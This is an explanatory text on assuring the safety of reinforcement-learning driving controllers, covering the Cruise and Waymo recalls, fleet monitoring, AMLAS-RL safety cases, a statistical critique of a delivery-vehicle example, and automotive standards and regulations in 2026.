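
When detection works, both rules give the same result. When the sensors can't see a person lying against the car, only the first rule lets the car move. The second rule would leave more cars blocking traffic after trivial bumps, so choosing between the rules means weighing a common inconvenience against a rare, severe injury.

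Road testing would find this fault slowly, whereas an engineer who thought of the situation could simulate it in an afternoon. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Mammoth Times' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the collisions were rarer than Cruise estimated.

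### The cars that passed stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals, and to remain stopped. For a car that has already stopped, the second part is

$$G\,\big((\text{stopped} \land \text{signals on}) \Rightarrow (\text{stopped}\ U\ \text{signals off})\big)$$

where U means "until". In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove past while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A test that only checked whether the car had stopped would have passed some of these drives.

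Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software included features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While waiting for a school bus, a car could conclude that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. Waiting for a school bus and keeping out of its way are both reasonable rules, but the car gave priority to the second when it should have kept waiting. Waymo did not state whether it had trained these features or written them by hand, so the case is not evidence about a reward function.

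The features had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which appeared only after a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Miles driven before that release therefore gave no evidence that the new version would stay stopped, even though the rule about school buses had not changed.

Field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then continued past the bus. Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October and updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

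The correction didn't end the violations. The Austin school district had counted 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year, and CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* reports that one took place on 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update.

Another incident, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

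This time the car may have had the right priorities but acted on wrong information. The specification therefore also has to cover the remote assistant, for example by requiring a second confirmation before the car passes anything that might be a school bus. Five human drivers passed the same bus, which raises the question of whether to judge the car against human drivers. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps estimate the added risk, but the law doesn't allow a car to pass because other drivers do.

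### What monitoring after release can feed back

Developers can run the specification's formulas on every drive the fleet records and log violations of each rule. They also need to count how often each rule applied, because 19 illegal passes of stopped school buses could come from 200 encounters or from 200,000, and neither the number of citations nor the total mileage shows which.

A log computed from the car's own perception contains the same mistakes as that perception. If the software had accepted the remote assistant's "No" as fact, the log for 12 January would show a car passing a bus with no active signals, which is legal. The evidence against the car came from video, and the bus had cameras on its stop arms. Police citations and public complaints are also useful because they don't depend on the car's perception, though they are too incomplete to give a rate.

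Written crash reports have a similar weakness, because the companies write them. Jang used a language model to classify the reports, with instructions to identify the striking vehicle from the points of contact alone. The model found only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact areas showed that the driverless car was the striking vehicle. In 46% of the crashes where a separate field named a police agency, the model classified the crash as too minor to report and the written account didn't mention the police. Teoh and colleagues think that reading such accounts will be unsustainable as fleets grow, and want companies to report mileage and crash types in a standard form.

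Near misses provide faster feedback than crashes because they are more frequent. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, with one crash per million miles and one near miss per 10,000. It would record about 4 crashes and 400 near misses a week. The random error in a week's data is about 50% for the crash rate but only 5% for the near-miss rate, so engineers could detect a 20% rise in near misses within a week or two. Near misses are useful only if they predict crashes. A car that brakes hard at shadows might have fewer near misses in front but more collisions from behind.

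When monitoring finds a bad drive, engineers can work out where the fault lies by asking four questions in order:

1. Does the specification count the drive as a violation? If not, a rule is missing or wrong.
2. Does the reward score the drive below a similar one without the bad behaviour? If not, the reward disagrees with the specification.
3. Does the controller repeat the behaviour in simulation when it receives correct information? If so, training fell short.
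4. If it doesn't, what differed on the road? The cause could be a sensor, the brakes or a remote assistant's answer.

The order matters because retraining can't supply a missing rule, and a larger penalty for passing school buses wouldn't have corrected the assistant's answer. One drive can also have several faults, so engineers should ask the later questions even after finding an error in the specification. They can then add the drive and variations on it to the simulation tests, since a controller can learn to handle one recorded bus stop without learning to wait at others.

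## Putting the evidence into a safety case

Engineers investigating a bad drive look for whichever of the four claims failed. In a safety case, they have to defend all four in writing, before release, to people who didn't build the car. Safety cases can be very long. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions an air traffic control safety case with more than 500 pages and references to about 400 other documents.

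### Claims, evidence and assumptions

A safety case begins with a broad claim, such as "this car keeps a safe distance on dry motorways". Engineers split it into narrower claims until they can support each one with evidence. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used way to diagram the resulting argument, with separate symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and context.

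Suppose one of the narrower claims is that the controller breaks the gap rule in fewer than one in 1,000 cut-ins. The evidence is 3,000 random simulated cut-ins without a violation, and the context is a dry motorway. One assumption is that the real brakes are at least as strong as the simulated ones. If a brake test shows they are weaker, the 3,000 results are still correct but no longer support the claim.

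*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. The method has six stages, each with a template argument that engineers complete for their own system. It is mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "pedestrian". Hawkins and colleagues suggest only that it may also be useful for reinforcement learning.

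The AMLAS template for the top-level claim explicitly includes the assumption that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. Hawkins and colleagues leave that assumption to be justified in the safety case for the whole system, so AMLAS doesn't cover the claim that the specification is right. If nobody writes the wider safety case, a 10-metre gap rule could pass through all six AMLAS stages without anyone questioning it.

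### How AMLAS-RL adapts the method

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning and called the result AMLAS-RL. It keeps the six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements the trained component has to meet.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team translates these into requirements for the trained policy. They should cover whole sequences of actions, because it is hard to say whether a single action is safe.
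3. **Data management.** The team writes a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan.
4. **Model learning.** The developers write the reward, train one or more policies and select the best using the internal tests.
5. **Verification.** A separate team tests the selected policy.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers put the policy into the complete system, test it there and log the events that lead up to any failure.

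The data stage changed the most. In supervised learning, the team assembles labelled examples and checks that they are relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. A reinforcement learner generates its own data by acting, so Imrie and colleagues apply the same four tests to the simulator and the training plan. The simulator must reproduce the real physics, cover the whole operating environment and supply inputs that resemble those from the real sensors. Training must include the important situations often enough.

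The verification team writes its plan independently, and the developers cannot see it, because they may train several policies and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose they train ten policies, each with a true success rate of 58%, and test each on 1,000 missions. The best of the ten would score about 60.4% on average through luck alone, and would appear to meet a 60% requirement. In a fresh test of 500 missions, that policy would reach 60% only about one time in five.

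The reward gets less scrutiny. Developers have to record it in a log, and Imrie and colleagues warn that the total reward during training gives little information about how the vehicle behaves. But none of the six stages includes a check of the reward against the requirements before training. A team could add one, for example by applying Knox and colleagues' eight sanity checks.

Other groups have proposed similar frameworks and demonstrated them on drones. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) uses its framework in three applications for small uncrewed aircraft. Senczyszyn's *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (2025) includes a hazard analysis adapted to reinforcement learning and uses drone navigation as its example.

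### An argument for systems that keep learning

*What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) presents an earlier safety argument for systems that keep learning after release. To support its top claim, that the system is acceptably safe, engineers have to show that the system is always either operating in a safe configuration, changing its behaviour safely, moving safely into a fail-safe state, or staying in that state.

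Bragg and Habli leave the evidence for these claims to later work. They also describe the choice of reward as a dilemma, because an overly protective reward could remove much of the benefit of reinforcement learning, while a lenient one could greatly increase the risk. They don't offer a method for choosing between the two.

Their structure is still useful for a car that stops learning before release, because every software update changes its behaviour. After one Waymo release, cars began passing stopped school buses, which would count against the claim that the system changes its behaviour safely. The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, which was supposed to be the safe response, so the move into a fail-safe state needs its own evidence. AMLAS-RL covers testing before release in much more detail, but it treats a fail-safe mechanism as optional. Imrie and colleagues suggest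 adding a shield if tests of the complete system go badly.

### The safety case for a model car

Sivakumar wrote a safety case for a controller that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to drive the Quanser QCar, a scale-model car, through a four-way junction without traffic lights. The two safety goals from the hazard analysis were to prevent collisions with other vehicles and to prevent unintended acceleration. One of the requirements derived from these goals was a success rate of at least 96% in avoiding collisions.

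Sivakumar used only three of the six AMLAS stages: scoping, safety requirements and deployment. The finished case contains three arguments and 10 items of documentation, which don't include the reward function. Full AMLAS has 34 items, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system. Sivakumar argues that only these three stages applied because the developers had already trained and tested the controller. But most of the evidence about a trained policy would come from the omitted stages, which cover data, training and verification.

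The remaining evidence is thin, and all of it comes from the controller's own developers. One requirement is that the car performs as expected in every situation it may meet at the junction, but the evidence consists of four scenarios. The three other cars each have two driving styles and five possible speeds, and the trained car can turn left, turn right or go straight on. If each of the other cars keeps to one style and one speed, there are 10 × 10 × 10 × 3 = 3,000 combinations, before counting different starting positions.

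The case also uses the successful runs both as evidence that the car meets its requirements and to validate the requirements themselves. A car that crosses the junction safely four times may well satisfy its requirements, but this doesn't show that the requirements are the right ones. Sivakumar deserves credit for publishing a case that others can examine, which companies seldom do.

### The delivery vehicle

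Imrie and colleagues illustrate AMLAS-RL with a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle. It has to reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and spending little time in eight unsafe zones, where something might damage its cargo. Everything starts in a random position. The vehicle begins with 250 units of energy and uses one per time step. The scoping stage produced three requirements:

- It reaches the goal before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 60%.
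- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle with a probability of at most 10%.

The reward at each step, as the text describes it, is

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - \text{penalty}$$

where D is the distance to the goal and β is a constant. The penalty is 0.1 for a step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision.

The developers trained the vehicle for 500 episodes and tested it on 1,000 random missions. The verification team then ran 500 random missions of its own, plus 250 that started close to the obstacle. The verifiers also recorded 5,000 missions to build a Markov model, which lists the vehicle's possible situations and the probability of moving from each one to the next. They used a model checker to calculate the results from it. The success rates and averages below are from Imrie and colleagues, and the intervals follow from the number of missions:

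| Test | Reached the goal in time (95% interval) | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 internal missions | 60.2% (57–63%) | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 random verification missions | 60.8% (57–65%) | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% (51–64%) | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Markov model from 5,000 missions | 60.4% (59–62%) | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the random tests and the model agree with the requirements, but the vehicle fails the requirements for success and unsafe zones when it starts near the obstacle. They recommend returning to the third stage to revise the plans. The process worked as intended, because the hidden plan exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed.

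### Where the delivery vehicle's argument fails

The case would have been weak even without the near-obstacle tests. The developers treated a measured success rate of 60.2% as meeting the 60% requirement, but the true rate could easily be 58%. With 1,000 missions, the vehicle would have to succeed in about 63% of them for the whole confidence interval to lie above 60%. If its true rate is 60.2%, showing that it exceeds 60% would take about 230,000 missions, so training a better vehicle would be quicker.

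The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain. The interval around 57.6% extends to 64%, so those 250 missions don't establish that the vehicle misses the 60% target. It's also unclear which missions the requirement covers. If it refers to the average over random starting positions, a lower rate in one difficult group doesn't violate it. But if every group of starting positions must meet the target, the random tests can't show compliance, because good results in other groups may offset poor results in one.

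The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, and an average can't show that every mission stayed within it. If four missions out of five spent no time in unsafe zones and the fifth spent 80 steps there, the average would be 16. An average of 15.94 guarantees only that no more than about 76% of the missions broke the limit. The near-obstacle average of 23.48 does show that at least one mission broke the limit, because the average can't exceed 20 steps unless at least one mission does. The team could have avoided the problem by counting the missions that broke the limit.

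The collision results are the strongest. In the random tests, the intervals lie entirely below 10%. Near the obstacle, the interval runs from about 5% to 12%, so compliance there is likely but not established. A small discrepancy also needs to be resolved, since 7.56% of 1,000 missions would be 75.6 collisions, which is not a whole number.

The Markov model adds very little independent support on these questions. Suppose 50 of 100 missions pass close to the obstacle and 10 of those collide. The model multiplies 50/100 by 10/50 and gets 10/100, the same figure as a simple count of collisions. The two figures match for any number of situations, as long as each probability is the observed share of moves. The model's 60.4% would then be the share of the 5,000 recorded missions that succeeded. Model checking is more useful for finding what a simple count can't show, such as which situations most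 often lead to a collision.

All four tests also used the same simulator. Imrie and colleagues say it captures the example perfectly because the vehicle exists only in simulation. For a real vehicle, hiding the plan from the developers would not protect against an error in a simulator that both teams used.

### Whether the reward matches the requirements

The example also lacks evidence that the reward agrees with the specification, and simple arithmetic shows that it doesn't. The progress terms cancel when summed, as in potential-based shaping, leaving only β times the total reduction in distance. Without discounting, a vehicle therefore earns the same for reaching the goal in 50 steps as in 500. The reward doesn't represent the energy limit, even though training episodes could last 500 steps, twice as long as the energy supply lasts.

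This may have affected the results. In the internal tests, 60.2% of missions succeeded, 7.56% ended in a collision, and the other 32% or so ran out of energy. Successful missions finished with 161 units left on average, so they took about 89 steps. If successful missions usually have plenty of energy to spare, the missions that ran out were probably not just slightly too slow. The vehicle may have been stuck or going in circles, and watching a few of those missions would show which.

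The reward doesn't contain the 20-step limit either. Two missions that each spend 19 steps in unsafe zones get the same total penalty as one mission with no such steps and another with 38, although only the mission with 38 breaks the limit. A vehicle trained on this reward learns to reduce the average number of unsafe steps. The team measured the same average, so its test can't reveal that the reward omits the limit.

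Some of the paper's formulas have a more basic problem. The printed reward subtracts a collision penalty of −10, so taken literally, the vehicle gains 10 by hitting the obstacle. The formulas for the model checker swap the labels for "collided" and "reached the goal", so taken literally, they require at least 60% of missions to end in a collision.

These are probably notation errors. The text describes the costs as penalties, and a vehicle that received a reward of 10 for every collision would be unlikely to collide in only 5% to 8% of missions. If the labels were correct as printed, the reported 60.4% and 5.8% would fail both checks. Imrie and colleagues link to their code, and an assessor should compare it with the formulas before accepting the case, because the code was used to train the vehicle. If the code had the same sign error, every result would need a new explanation.

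### What the standards require

Four standards cover most of the evidence that car makers put into safety cases. ISO 26262, on functional safety, deals with hazards from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It requires a hazard analysis, safety requirements graded by risk, test results and a safety case. Sivakumar followed the standard's hazard analysis for the model car. But a car that tailgates because its reward encouraged tailgating has no such fault, since its software is working as its developers built it.

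ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers such hazards, including those caused by inadequate specifications and by components that perform too poorly for the task. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, test the car in them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of.

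ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) builds on both standards to cover artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It requires an assurance argument for the AI system, with evidence about its safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring in use. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the complete vehicle and an independent assessment. UL 4600 lists the subjects the case must address but does not set pass marks.

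None of the four sets a test that a reward function must pass. A manufacturer could include a reward audit as evidence under ISO 21448 or ISO/PAS 8800, and an assessor could reasonably ask for one. Neither is certain, especially if the assessor's experience is with supervised learning, where there is no reward to audit.

### What the law requires in late 2026

International rules are moving towards safety cases. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted GTR No. 26, a global technical regulation on automated driving (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). At the same session, it adopted UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some lighter vehicles, according to the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs.

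GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the technical regulation's main requirements as a safety management system; tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads; a safety case; and monitoring after release. Manufacturers must also show that the system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. A June 2026 proposal would require them to document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. This documentation would help an assessor judge whether simulation results hold on the road, but none of the listed requirements would oblige a manufacturer to disclose its reward function.

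Neither text binds manufacturers yet. A UN official quoted by CTV News expected entry into force in January 2027. The United Nations (2026) sent out its formal notice about Regulation 185 on 30 July, and the regulation will apply in each participating country that doesn't object or opt out. The position in October 2026 is therefore as follows:

| Rules | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | In force | Tests, and an audit of the documented safety design |
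| UN Regulation 185 and GTR No. 26 | Adopted, not yet in force | Safety management system, tests, safety case, monitoring |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles | In force | Safety analysis, tests, credibility of simulation tools, audit, reports from service |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Passed, with the main authorisation scheme planned for 2027 | To be judged against careful and competent human drivers |
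| US federal rules | No approval before sale | Manufacturers' own certification, and crash reports |

The EU's AI Act comes closest to mentioning reward functions. It requires the technical documentation for high-risk systems to include what the system "is designed to optimise for", which for a controller trained by reinforcement learning is most naturally its reward. But this requirement doesn't apply directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules.

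### How to assess a safety case

The new UN rules rely more on safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, as a Japanese representative explained at a UN session in March 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also contrasts the approach with a single performance threshold. The approach makes sense because developers can tune a car to a fixed list of tests, and no list could cover every kind of automated vehicle. However, a regulator that accepts safety cases depends heavily on its assessors. An inexperienced assessor might approve a case as thin as the one for the model car because it has the right diagrams and headings.

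UN working groups are therefore writing guidance for assessors. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the draft advises on evidence and is meant to help manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules in the same way. The working group expected a revised version at its September 2026 session. Common guidance would help with the delivery vehicle's requirements, for example, where one assessor might accept a success rate of 60.2% and another might require the whole interval to be above 60%.

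Software may also help, but mainly with drafting. Sivakumar had GPT-4, a language model from 2023, generate safety cases and compared them with published ones. The generated cases were moderately accurate and highly similar in meaning to the published ones. But high similarity, like text overlap between formulas, can hide an important change, such as replacing "each mission stays below 20 steps" with "missions average below 20 steps". Newer models may well do better, but they would need a test that catches this kind of change.

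A more reliable method is to look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence irrelevant. The assessor writes down the most damaging objection to each claim and asks the manufacturer for evidence against it. For the delivery vehicle, one defeater is a single mission with 21 steps in unsafe zones. The manufacturer has to examine the individual missions to answer this objection, because an average isn't enough.

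Assessors also have to consider the four claims together. The car is acceptable only if all of them are true, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If an assessor is 95% sure of each claim, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

For a car trained on a gap rule, the case could have this structure:

| Claim | Evidence | Objection that would defeat it |
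|---|---|---|
| The specification is right | Legal analysis, brake tests on wet roads, and human review of drives that only just comply | A drive obeys every rule, but competent reviewers judge it dangerous, such as following 10.1 metres behind another car at 112 km/h |
| The reward agrees with the specification | A proof or model check of the translation, and returns calculated for pairs of drives with the discount factor used in training | A drive that breaks the rule earns a higher return than a similar drive that keeps it |
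| The trained controller satisfies the specification | Hidden tests with a stated traffic mix, a search for violations, and proofs with their assumptions listed | The interval around the measured violation rate extends above the permitted rate, or a proof assumes stronger brakes than the car has |
| The result holds on the road | Matching tests in simulation and on a track, and fleet records that count how often the rule applied | The real car fails scenarios that it passes in simulation, or most of the road data come from an earlier software release |
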